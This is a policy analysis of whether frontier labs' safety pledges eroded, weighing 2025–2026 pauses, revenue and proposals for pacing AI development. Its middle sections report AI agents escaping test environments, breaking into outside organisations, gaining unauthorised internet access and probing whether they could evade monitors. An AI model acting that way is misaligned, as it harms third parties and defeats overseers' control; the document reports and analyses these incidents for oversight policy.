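At Google DeepMind, the institute couldn't tell which internal body could halt a release without the agreement of senior executives.

Under California's frontier AI law, the state can seek penalties from a large developer that breaks its own published framework. The developer can still rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change. Anthropic says it uses separate documents to cover legal requirements that differ from its scaling policy, so some promises in the policy may have no legal force.

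### Erosion or correction?

A company might revise its safety pledge because it is becoming less cautious or because it is fixing a bad rule, and the revised text can be the same either way. Timing alone doesn't settle which reason applies. If a company loosens a limit just as a model approaches it, its caution may be eroding, but that is also when its staff would discover that a test doesn't work.

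A company correcting an unworkable rule would look for one that was equally demanding but easier to apply. Anthropic did something like this when it replaced rigid lists of controls with a requirement to argue that a model is safe, but not when it replaced its pledge to pause. The reports and reviews that came with version 3.0 take real work, but they are much less of a burden than stopping. Across the four companies, rules about disclosure mostly became stricter, while promises to hold back a model became weaker or more conditional. If the companies were only correcting unworkable rules, we would expect some promises to pause to have become firmer as well.

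The documents support claim B in a limited form. Some of the old promises were badly designed, and correcting them was sensible. But the leading companies also now promise to give up less than they once did, and Anthropic gave competition as its reason. Their written commitments have eroded, but this doesn't necessarily mean that they act less cautiously, because a company can promise less and still hold back more models than it used to.

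Evidence from inside the companies could show more clearly whether the change was erosion or correction. Erosion would look more likely if Anthropic's staff had concluded in early 2026 that its next models would break the old pledge, and correction would look more likely if they had found that no test could show whether a model met the standard. The outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic could ask to see any such assessments.

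Companies that weakened their pledges only because rivals would not match them should welcome a law that binds everyone, including its expensive parts. Amodei has proposed such a law, with mandatory testing and limits on pace, but we will learn more from how Anthropic lobbies over the details than from the proposal itself. An earlier test will be the policy framework on the speed of AI development that Anthropic plans to publish by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). If the framework limits Anthropic's own speed regardless of what its rivals do, the company will have restored part of what it gave up in February 2026.

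## What the leading labs did when caution was costly

The leading labs' acts of restraint are better evidence of their caution than their pledges are, and an act is most convincing when nothing forced the company to take it. The last column of this table therefore gives the incident or pressure that came before each act.

| Date | Act | What the company gave up | How long | What came first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
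| February 2025 | Anthropic held Claude 3.7 Sonnet for extra tests | An earlier launch | Almost a week | A warning from its own safety staff |
| July 2025 | OpenAI postponed its open-weight model | A summer launch date | A few weeks | No known incident |
| February–June 2026 | Anthropic held back Mythos | Part of its lead | About four months | No known incident |
| First half of 2026 | Anthropic refused some military uses | Good relations with the US government | Several months | Government pressure to agree |
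| August 2026 | OpenAI paused some training | Progress on its latest models | Two weeks, longer for its largest run | The Hugging Face break-in; tests of Astra |
| August 2026 | Anthropic paused some training and cyber tests | Progress on models and new product features | Several weeks | Break-ins by its own models |
| September 2026 | OpenAI halted frontier training | Progress and internal use | 11 days | A model reached the internet |
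| September 2026 | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | An October launch | Open-ended | Unauthorised behaviour in tests |
| November 2026 | Anthropic delayed pre-training | Progress on its next model | At least six weeks | No incident, according to Anthropic |

Google DeepMind, the third leader, doesn't appear to have announced a comparable pause.

### Short delays and quicker tests in 2025

In February 2025 Anthropic was about to release Claude 3.7 Sonnet when its safety staff warned Dario Amodei that the model might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were preparing their own launches, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He ordered further tests anyway, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less capable than they had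 feared, and Anthropic released it. Amodei couldn't have known the delay would be short when he ordered the tests, because a bad result would have obliged the company to weaken the model or hold it back for longer.

That July, Sam Altman postponed OpenAI's open-weight model indefinitely to run more safety tests. He said OpenAI could not take the model back once it was out, the Russian news site Rambler reported. Safety may not have been the only reason for the delay, since OpenAI's vice-president of research said the team also wanted more time to perfect the model. OpenAI released it in early August.

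Routine testing moved in the opposite direction. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some staff and outside testers only days to assess its newest models, compared with months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work faster. That is plausible for known dangers, but people still need time to find dangers that no test covers. OpenAI's revised safety framework, published the same month, dropped a requirement to test fine-tuned models, versions trained further for a particular purpose. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, criticised the omission in TechRider's *Manipularea și dezinformarea, eliminate de OpenAI din lista riscurilor critice*.

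Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with its strictest protections so far. In 2023, it had promised to work out detailed warning tests for the next level of danger by the time a model needed those protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that it had not done so. Anthropic answered that the promise was outdated and that it had revised the policy in October 2024.

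### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face and four other services that OpenAI has not named, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. OpenAI then reviewed its models' past activity. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

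Three other companies disclosed similar break-ins within two months. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the year's incidents, which came to light in different ways. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and announced on 30 July that Claude had broken into three organisations. In August Meta reported that its Muse model had entered another company's systems, and blamed a mistake in the set-up of a test by an outside firm. Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, but Google disclosed this only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it.

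These were all tests of how well the models could attack computer systems. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) explains that Anthropic had switched off its models' usual safeguards for the tests. The break-ins are therefore weak evidence of how the companies' products behave with safeguards on. A company that never tests its models for hacking can't have an accident during such tests, but it is probably less careful than a company that runs them.

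However, the leaders ran these tests in environments that let dangerous models reach real organisations. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company's new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI could have adopted those standards before the break-in. Until then, it had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered all training and use of models with access to tools. By this measure OpenAI was less cautious than its publications suggested, because it put off an expensive precaution until its models had harmed someone else.

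More incidents followed in September. The Russian outlet The Insider reported that agents collecting data from US federal websites had gone beyond their tasks. KTVU's list also includes an attempt to hack a Canadian government website. Transluce, a research lab that studies AI behaviour, saw similarities to earlier activity by OpenAI's agents but couldn't confidently attribute the attempt to them. If investigators can't always tell whose agent was responsible, the public list is probably incomplete even for the leading labs.

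### Why followers report fewer incidents

Meta is the only follower on KTVU's list, but the other followers' absence doesn't show that they are safer, because a break-in becomes public only if somebody notices it, traces it to the right company and reports it. Suppose one lab's models cause 10 incidents a year and the lab finds and publishes 80% of them, while another lab's models cause 30 and it publishes only 10%. The first lab would report eight incidents and the second would report three.

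To find such incidents, Anthropic had to search a very large number of old test runs, which is possible only if a company has kept detailed logs and is willing to pay for people or models to read them. A company that keeps few logs may never learn what its agents did. Even a company that finds an incident may not tell the public promptly, as Google's four-month silence shows. Chinese developers have no general duty to disclose incidents to the public, and no developer can monitor what people do with an open-weight model on their own computers.

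Followers may also have had fewer incidents because their models are less capable. In the British and American governments' simulated attack, Kimi K3 made much less progress than the best American models. Any safety that comes from weaker models would disappear as followers caught up, so it isn't a reason to be comfortable with a follower in the lead. None of this proves that followers have had more incidents, but the incident counts are a poor basis for comparison until outsiders can check every company's logs in the same way.

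### Pauses that followed incidents

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August. For two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its test environments and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned run remained on hold until the company restarted it on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Smaller training runs continued throughout.

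OpenAI attributed the pause to the Hugging Face break-in and to early evidence that its Astra model might have reached the critical threshold for cyberattack. It was also under political pressure. A week before the announcement, Senator Bernie Sanders had written to Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg to demand that they stop development, The Insider reported, drawing on the Guardian's coverage. OpenAI wouldn't say when the slowdown began, but if the two weeks were over by 18 August, they had begun by 4 August, before Sanders wrote. That would make the break-in a better explanation than the letter.

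The pause has ended, but OpenAI still pays for its new monitoring, which it estimates adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work being monitored. The company later described the pause as its commitment to slow or stop "put into action". This is fair, although OpenAI acted on the commitment only after other organisations had suffered the damage.

Anthropic responded to its own models' break-ins in much the same way. It halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). The training pause lasted several weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Axios reports that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and that product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had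 to meet security criteria before it could return to its previous work. The reassigned engineers were about 5% of Anthropic's technical staff, based on its September headcount. Delaying product features also costs money more directly than delaying research does.

OpenAI's second halt began around 20 September, after a research model gained limited internet access it was not supposed to have. This time the company stopped both reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days after it stopped, but did not announce this until 23 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement.

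During the halt, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its research environments. The agents escaped from some of the environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. This suggests that the August pause was too short, because OpenAI had resumed training in environments that its agents could still escape. In its defence, the company looked for weaknesses and published what it found. It also reported that the agents had found no easy way to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors.

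On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents evade monitoring for hundreds of actions. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards it was using, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

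OpenAI's costliest decision may have been to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in late September, when the model was almost ready to sell. OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and the company said it had to weigh the model's abilities against its unauthorised behaviour. But customers also dislike a model that acts without their permission, so the decision would have made some commercial sense even to a company that wasn't worried about catastrophe. OpenAI was also already selling GPT-6 Astra. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that, according to Reuters' sources, OpenAI's growth accelerated after that launch.

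Restraint after an incident still shows some caution, since a reckless company could have fixed the immediate fault and carried on. But it is weaker evidence for claim A, because almost any company would slow down for a while if its models had just broken into other people's systems and it faced lawsuits, investigations and angry customers. A company that slows down only after accidents will also act too late if the worst accident is one that nobody can recover from.

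### Restraint without an incident

Anthropic's longest known delay of the period was to its Mythos model. In October 2026 Amodei wrote on X that the company had held Mythos back from February to June, and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog article from Tech Trenches, quotes the post. Anthropic also dropped its pledge to pause in February, the month the delay began.

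Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos is the best evidence that a leader will give up its position for safety, but the estimate of what the company lost comes from Amodei, who gave it months later while defending the company. A company can also use an unreleased model to write code and do research, so holding back Mythos probably reduced Anthropic's sales more than it slowed progress on the next model.

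Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which lasted several months, is better documented by outside sources. The company refused to let the US military use its tools in certain offensive operations, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with the government and military contractors. In late June the Commerce Department lifted export restrictions on two of Anthropic's models, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, which cites Politico. In its share prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that its public positions could still lead to investigations, selective enforcement, worse treatment in government purchasing and visa problems for its staff.

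Here the pressure on Anthropic was to give way, so outside demands for caution can't explain its refusal. That refusal shows that Anthropic will defy a powerful customer over a principle. But the dispute was about how a customer could use existing models, and a company could turn down military work while building more dangerous models as fast as possible. The refusal also doesn't seem to have hurt the business much overall, since revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 14 times what it was a year earlier.

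Anthropic delayed pre-training from November to January, the clearest case of a leading lab slowing the development of a new model without an incident of its own to explain it. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei said no security problem had prompted the decision, and that he wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". The July break-ins must still have influenced the company's thinking, and many of its employees were worried about its unreleased models.

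Anthropic is using the delay partly to build highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Some of this work protects Anthropic's trade secrets as well as the public, so even a company with no interest in catastrophic risk would have reason to do it. Anthropic's work on alignment and monitoring is harder to explain by commercial self-interest.

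Anthropic accepted two further limits. It will wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research on making later models more capable, though safety research is exempt. Scripps News reports that it has also paused the general release of new frontier models. However, Anthropic kept updating its existing lines. Tech Trenches points out that it released new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

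Tech Trenches also objects that the delay was old news by the time Amodei announced it. Anthropic had already told investors in its prospectus, filed on 26 October, that it had recently put off pre-training a new model "for more than a month". That earlier disclosure makes the delay more believable, because companies face legal penalties for false statements in a prospectus, and Anthropic disclosed the delay as a business risk just before it asked investors for money. Tech Trenches' stronger objection is that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see training begin. The embedded evaluators now working at Anthropic could check the dates, but Mowshowitz reports that the labs have not given such evaluators the full employee-like access they promised.

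Overall, Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no choice. The record fits that description. Anthropic has more examples than OpenAI of restraint that wasn't prompted by an incident, but most of the evidence about its motives comes from Anthropic itself.

### How much six weeks costs

Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because only a few months usually separate the leading American developers, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. The cost depends on which rival we have in mind:

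| Lead over the rival | Share of the lead that six weeks uses up |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% |
| 6 months | 23% |
| 12 months | 12% |

The delay is therefore a real sacrifice in competition with a close American rival, but it uses up only a modest part of the lead over Chinese developers. These shares are upper limits, since Anthropic expects to recover some of the lost time.

A lab that pauses also loses less ground when its rivals pause. OpenAI's two training pauses totaled about 25 days, and it shelved a finished model. A day of reinforcement learning isn't equivalent to a day of pre-training, so we can't just subtract one company's delays from the other's. But the two closest competitors both slowed down within four months, without an agreement, and each lost less ground as a result.

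The six-week delay seems to offset only a small part of the recent speedup in development. METR examined Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. An advance that took 52 weeks at the old pace would take 26 weeks at the new one, or 32 with the delay. Safety researchers would have 20 fewer weeks to prepare for it. AI may speed up their work too, but it would have to do so by about 60% for them to get as much done before each advance as they did a year ago.

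### Restraint and revenue

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company and its founders sold $81.31 billion of shares in the largest stock-market debut on record, according to *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026). Private placements added another $26 billion, bringing the total to more than $107 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The sale price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion.

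Revenue had grown just as quickly. Anthropic told Big Technology for *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) that its annualised revenue was $1.4 billion in March 2025. By the end of October 2026, it was $81 billion. A week's revenue was therefore about $27 million around the time of the Claude 3.7 Sonnet delay and about $1.6 billion when Anthropic postponed its next model. The Paypers reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached $50 billion by October.

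More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. In October, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose by $10 billion. If delaying a new model by six weeks also delayed all growth at that pace by six weeks, annualised revenue at any given point would be about $14 billion lower than without the delay. The actual difference would probably be smaller, because growth also comes from new customers for existing models.

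Publicly known delays were generally longer in 2026 than in 2025, even though each week was worth far more by then. They lasted from under a week to a few weeks in 2025, and from 11 days to about four months in 2026. This is the opposite of what the simplest version of claim B predicts, which is that restraint shrinks as the money grows. Some earlier delays may never have become public, but a lab is unlikely to have concealed one as long as the Mythos delay throughout 2025.

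In the summer of 2022 Anthropic, then a start-up of about 50 people, finished its first Claude chatbot and decided not to release it. Amodei wanted more time for safety testing and feared starting a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later and the race began anyway, which likely cost Anthropic billions of dollars, according to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*. Claude came out in early 2023. Anthropic had delayed a fairly harmless model for several months when it was still a poor company. In 2025 a richer company held back a more dangerous model for less than a week.

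That fits claim B, but Amodei's reason for waiting had also changed, since he could no longer prevent a race that had already started. The obvious explanation for the return of longer delays in 2026 is that the models had become much more dangerous. To isolate the effect of money, we would have to compare equally dangerous models at richer and poorer companies, and nobody has done that. The evidence rules out a steady decline in restraint, but the labs might have waited even longer with less money at stake.

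Money can also make waiting easier. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand when it filed its prospectus, by Mowshowitz's reading, so a six-week delay did not threaten its survival. But it has committed to spending at least $417 billion on chips and servers, which is more than five years of revenue at October's rate, and it must pay whether or not its next model is ready. In the third quarter it had an operating loss of $567 million, after making a profit in the second.

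Mowshowitz found that the core business plan in Anthropic's prospectus is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton business school, told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) that the company was asking investors to fund this race while admitting that "capability could outpace safety". Investors who bought shares on those terms have reason to object if Anthropic keeps delaying its next model.

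Investors haven't objected so far. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei published his essay about the delay. This is poor evidence that investors like caution, because the prospectus had already disclosed the delay. Tech Trenches also notes that the index compiler MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close that day, which forced index funds to buy the shares.

Anthropic chose the delay before it had public shareholders, so the delay doesn't show how they affect the company's caution. Amodei says he will extend it if he isn't satisfied with progress on safety by January. Whether to extend it will be his first decision of this kind while answering to public shareholders.

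## Should present developers set the pace? The arguments and their limits

People who want today's leading labs to stay ahead disagree about how fast those labs should go. Some think they should go as fast as they can, so that less careful developers don't overtake them. Others want them to build a large enough lead that they can slow down safely. The same worry about careless developers can also support setting the pace by law instead of leaving it to companies.

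### Four strategies

The main options are:

- Full speed: the most cautious labs race to stay ahead.
- Spending the lead: they slow down for safety work, but only for as long as they remain in front.
- Slowing alone: one lab slows down even if it falls behind.
- Slowing together: an agreement or a law slows every developer.

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, calls the second option "burning a lead" and points out that a lab can do it only for as long as its lead lasts. If every lab is racing to build a lead to use later, nobody may have much of one. A lab that slows alone can keep publishing safety research for others to use, and may put more of its resources into it, but the companies still racing continue to create the danger it wanted to avoid. Slowing together solves that problem if someone can check on every developer and stop those who cheat, though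 whoever does the checking then holds a great deal of power.

### A test with invented numbers

Suppose a cautious lab runs a 20% risk of catastrophe if it arrives first at full speed, and a 12% risk if it arrives first after slowing down. A follower that arrives first runs a 40% risk. If q is the follower's chance of arriving first, then

total risk = (1 − q) × leader's risk + q × follower's risk.

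If the rival has a 10% chance (q) of finishing first when the leader goes at full speed, the total risk is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 40%, or 22%. If the leader slows alone, the total risk is 12% + 28% × q. Slowing alone therefore makes the world safer only if q stays below about 36%, which is more than triple its full-speed value.

That limit depends heavily on how careless the follower is:

| Follower's risk | Total risk at full speed | Slowing alone helps while the follower's chance is below |
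|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 100% |
| 25% | 20.5% | 65% |
| 40% | 22% | 36% |
| 80% | 26% | 21% |

The more unusual the leader's caution is, the worse it is if the leader loses the lead. If the follower is just as careful, it helps for the leader to slow down unilaterally, unless the follower is certain to win.

If Anthropic slowed down alone, the company most likely to pass it would be OpenAI or Google DeepMind, whose safety grades are fairly close to its own. That puts Anthropic near the top of the table, where slowing alone is a good bet. If all three companies slowed and nobody else did, the next in line would be Meta, xAI or a Chinese developer, and the limit could be much lower. So fear of careless followers is a better argument against a pause by all three than against a pause by one, although people often use it against both.

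Extra time can also raise the limit. A follower that wins because the leader slowed down would finish later than the leader would have, with more safety research to draw on. If that lowered the follower's risk from 40% to 30%, slowing alone would help as long as the follower's chance of winning stayed below about 56%. Fear of what a rival would do with a working system lowers the limit. Someone who thinks the rival's success would be half as bad as a catastrophe should in effect treat its 40% risk as 70%, which lowers the limit to about 22%.

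The same formula gives a rough comparison of all four strategies, with the follower's risk at 40%:

| Strategy | Leader's risk | Follower's chance | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 20% | 10% | 22% |
| Spending the lead | 16% | 15% | 19.6% |
| Slowing alone | 12% | 30% | 20.4% |
| Slowing together | 12% | 10% | 14.8% |

Slowing together gives the best result in this example, even though the law only stops the follower from gaining on the leaders and doesn't make it more careful. But if the law doesn't cover a follower, the leaders are slowing alone relative to that company, and the 36% limit applies again.

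### The race to the top

In the second of his pacing essays, Dario Amodei says that Anthropic's race to the top means showing that careful work is possible, publishing techniques that others can use, and making rivals compete for staff and customers on safety. It does not mean racing at full speed to finish a safe system before someone else finishes a dangerous one. But the strategy works best when Anthropic is ahead, and he concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field." He says Anthropic has tried to manage this tension for six years, imperfectly, but he thinks its record justifies the approach.

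With the invented numbers, if Anthropic's example lowered the follower's risk from 40% to 30%, the total risk at full speed would fall by one point, from 22% to 21%, because the follower seldom arrives first. That gain would disappear if leading also sped up the field enough to raise Anthropic's own risk from 20% to a little over 21%. The race to the top is worth more if several companies will eventually run dangerous systems, because each company's care then matters, whichever came first.

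Rivals do sometimes copy a demanding safety practice, as when OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising to let outside evaluators work inside the company. But they can also copy speed. Mowshowitz, who considers Anthropic's safety standard far too low, describes the company as running two races at once and drawing others into both.

Amodei answers that the risk isn't fixed and that careful developers can make it very small. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz says the essay doesn't explain why Amodei believes Anthropic can build it safely, or why he would notice if he were wrong. This matters for every strategy that lets the leading developer decide whether to stop. A company that will stop only when it loses confidence in its own methods needs to be good at finding their faults, but it has strong financial reasons not to look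 for them.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

Amodei's public position changed quickly in 2026. In June he asked for mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biology, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). By September he wanted companies to improve their models more slowly.

Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he had not supported a pause in 2023 because models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so researchers would have had little to study in the extra time. He compared studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

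He had come to believe this time was needed because AI was speeding up AI research and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being told to. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a personal forecast, and he gave no calculation for it.

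His September plan had three steps. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, then companies in democracies would coordinate on standards and limits to the rate of progress, and then democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. He noted that some coordination between competitors is legally difficult without government support. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his view that companies should work on voluntary standards in the meantime, because laws take time.

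In November he proposed five principles for a federal law that would cover only companies at or near the frontier. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the details:

- Companies would assess risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release, and would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
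- Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators.
- Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. An agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.
- Regulators could stop a model from passing set levels of capability until its safety had improved to match.

The waiting period is the most original of these. If a new generation of models takes six months and no useful work could happen during the wait, the rule would stretch that to eight or nine months. The actual slowdown would be smaller, since staff could keep using the previous model. The rule would have far more effect in the runaway case that Amodei is worried about, where AI takes over the whole process. Even if a model could design its successor instantly, a 60-day wait would allow only about six generations a year, and a 90-day wait about four. Companies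 might get around the rule by making many small improvements, none of which counted as "much more capable", so that definition would need as much care as the number of days.

Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of the wait on itself. Tech Trenches objects that the company decides what counts as exempt safety work, which is hard to tell apart from capabilities work. For example, a technique for making a model follow instructions can serve both. Diario TI reports that Amodei presents the wait, the postponed training run and the company's other measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

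On the fifth principle, Amodei prefers capability thresholds to a cap on computing power. Choosing the threshold values is the hardest part, but he proposes none and suggests that an agency such as CAISI should set them.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Any agreement to slow down depends on each company knowing what the others are doing. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step towards checking that, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would have ongoing access, as employees do. They would verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished product. An evaluator with this access could check whether Anthropic used a new model only for safety work during its first 14 days.

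Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. According to Mowshowitz, even well-meaning companies have found it difficult to give full access because they have trade secrets to protect. This is a serious limitation, since training methods are among a lab's most valuable secrets and among the things an evaluator most needs to see.

The labs also trust few organisations. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a podcast on AI and China, refers to METR's "monopoly on trust". Under a monopoly, a lab can't shop around for a more lenient evaluator the way New York's drivers could with garages. But one small organisation that has to watch every frontier lab may miss a lot, and will find it harder to criticise a company whose cooperation it needs.

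Under the September plan, an evaluator could report a broken promise but not stop a training run. Evaluators make it easier for willing companies to trust one another, but a careless follower could refuse to let them in. Amodei's November proposal would remove that choice and give regulators the power to act on what evaluators found.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

On 30 November, the day Amodei's second essay appeared, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) attributes the proposal to Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. The proposal would limit how intelligent AI becomes relative to people and require developers to demonstrate safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and human abilities grew.

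Altman and Brockman's reason for a limit goes beyond Amodei's argument. They write that even a perfectly aligned system might escape human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. If so, alignment research alone can't justify going further. People would also have to decide how far beyond their understanding they were willing to let AI systems get.

OpenAI wants to measure capability mainly by perplexity, which it calls "our closest approximation of model IQ". Models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. If a model assigns probability P to a text of N tokens,

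perplexity = P^(−1/N).

A perplexity of 16 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better.

A model's perplexity depends on how it divides up the text. Suppose two models give the same passage a probability of 2^−1000. One splits it into 250 tokens and has a perplexity of 16, while the other splits it into 200 and has a perplexity of 32, though they predict the passage equally well. Researchers can correct for this by measuring uncertainty per character. Correcting for a model that saw the test passage in training is harder. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much better at attacking computers without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a limit based on perplexity alone could miss some of the most dangerous progress, though OpenAI says it would use perplexity alongside other tests.

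OpenAI would focus the first threshold on whether people can still monitor a model, because monitoring has become harder as models have improved. It says it now makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. It has started publishing its perplexity results to help create a shared measure, although competitors could learn from them.

OpenAI favours an industry in which many companies can succeed, partly because competition prevents any one of them from gaining too much power. This differs from the argument for protecting a cautious leader, though a company that no longer holds a clear lead has its own reasons to prefer such an industry.

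### Whether AI has to be a race

Grace thinks people assume too quickly that economic pressure will overwhelm any attempt at restraint. Governments and scientists have held back many valuable technologies out of concern for safety or ethics. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Researchers in most countries do not pursue human cloning, apparently without any explicit agreement between governments. Useful inventions can also go undeveloped for years without any opposition. Alexander Fleming noticed what mould did to bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

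These cases show that countries can forgo an advantage for decades. AI is a harder case than most of them, because it already earns its developers tens of billions of dollars a year and few people find it repugnant. Regulators also had authority over vaccine trials before anyone wanted to run them, whereas in AI they would have to impose limits on companies that are already racing.

Carlsmith objects that the incentive to race depends on what the other side does, though people often describe AI as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing regardless. In his example with two countries, the chance of extinction is 50% if yours builds superintelligence first, 60% if the other does, and 10% if neither rushes. You have a strong argument for rushing if the other country is certain to rush, but if it holds back, rushing raises the risk of extinction by 40 percentage points.

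Suppose a country values a surviving world that it leads at 1, extinction at 0, and a surviving world in which neither country rushed at m. Against a rival that holds back, rushing is worth 0.5 and holding back is worth 0.9 × m. Holding back is therefore better if m is more than about 0.56, so the country would prefer to race only if it valued the world it leads more than about 1.8 times as much as the one in which neither rushed.

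Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Each side wants to do what it expects the other to do, so insisting that a rival will certainly race can help cause the race. But Carlsmith admits that this reasoning fails if one side doesn't believe in the danger. That country or company will rush regardless, and may not want an agreement. Trailing developers whose leaders play down catastrophic risk are therefore a problem, even if their present models are harmless.

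Carlsmith favours having the ability to slow down, which he calls "building the brakes", and using it if the evidence gets worse. He thinks that people who accept that survival might require restraint but reject all restraint are in effect planning to die in those cases. He also concedes that some forms of restraint could do more harm than good in practice, particularly international ones that put a central authority in charge of AI. Someone who holds his position could support preparations now and still oppose a particular treaty later.

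### When every lab thinks it is the careful one

Each leading lab has reasons to trust itself more than its rivals, and both OpenAI and Anthropic began as supposedly safer alternatives to an existing lab. If three companies each believe that their own risk is 20% and their rivals' is 40%, at most one can be right, but all three will conclude that they must not lose the race.

Overconfidence in its own caution always makes a lab less willing to slow down. Suppose every lab actually runs a 20% risk. According to the earlier table, any of them should be willing to slow down. But a lab that thinks its rivals run a 40% risk will refuse if it puts their chance of overtaking above 36%. A lab that underrates its own caution would be too willing to slow down, but few companies seem to make that mistake.

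Outsiders can compare the labs, and the scorecards support some of Anthropic's confidence that it is more cautious than its rivals. The evidence is much stronger for the comparison with xAI than for the one with OpenAI. A lab that cites its superior caution as a reason to race should at least be able to say which rival it means and what evidence it has about that rival.

### Rules that favour the companies that ask for them

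David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules for their own benefit. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, made a similar complaint about Amodei's November proposals. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his argument that rules only the largest labs can afford to follow would let those labs keep new competitors out of the market. He also complained that Amodei discusses at length how to align AI but not how to align the officials who would have the power to shut it down.

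An invented figure can illustrate the cost part of the objection. If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would be about 0.06% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in October 2026, but 10% of the revenue of a rival that earned $500 million. Amodei would exempt smaller companies, which helps start-ups that build on other companies' models but not those trying to reach the frontier.

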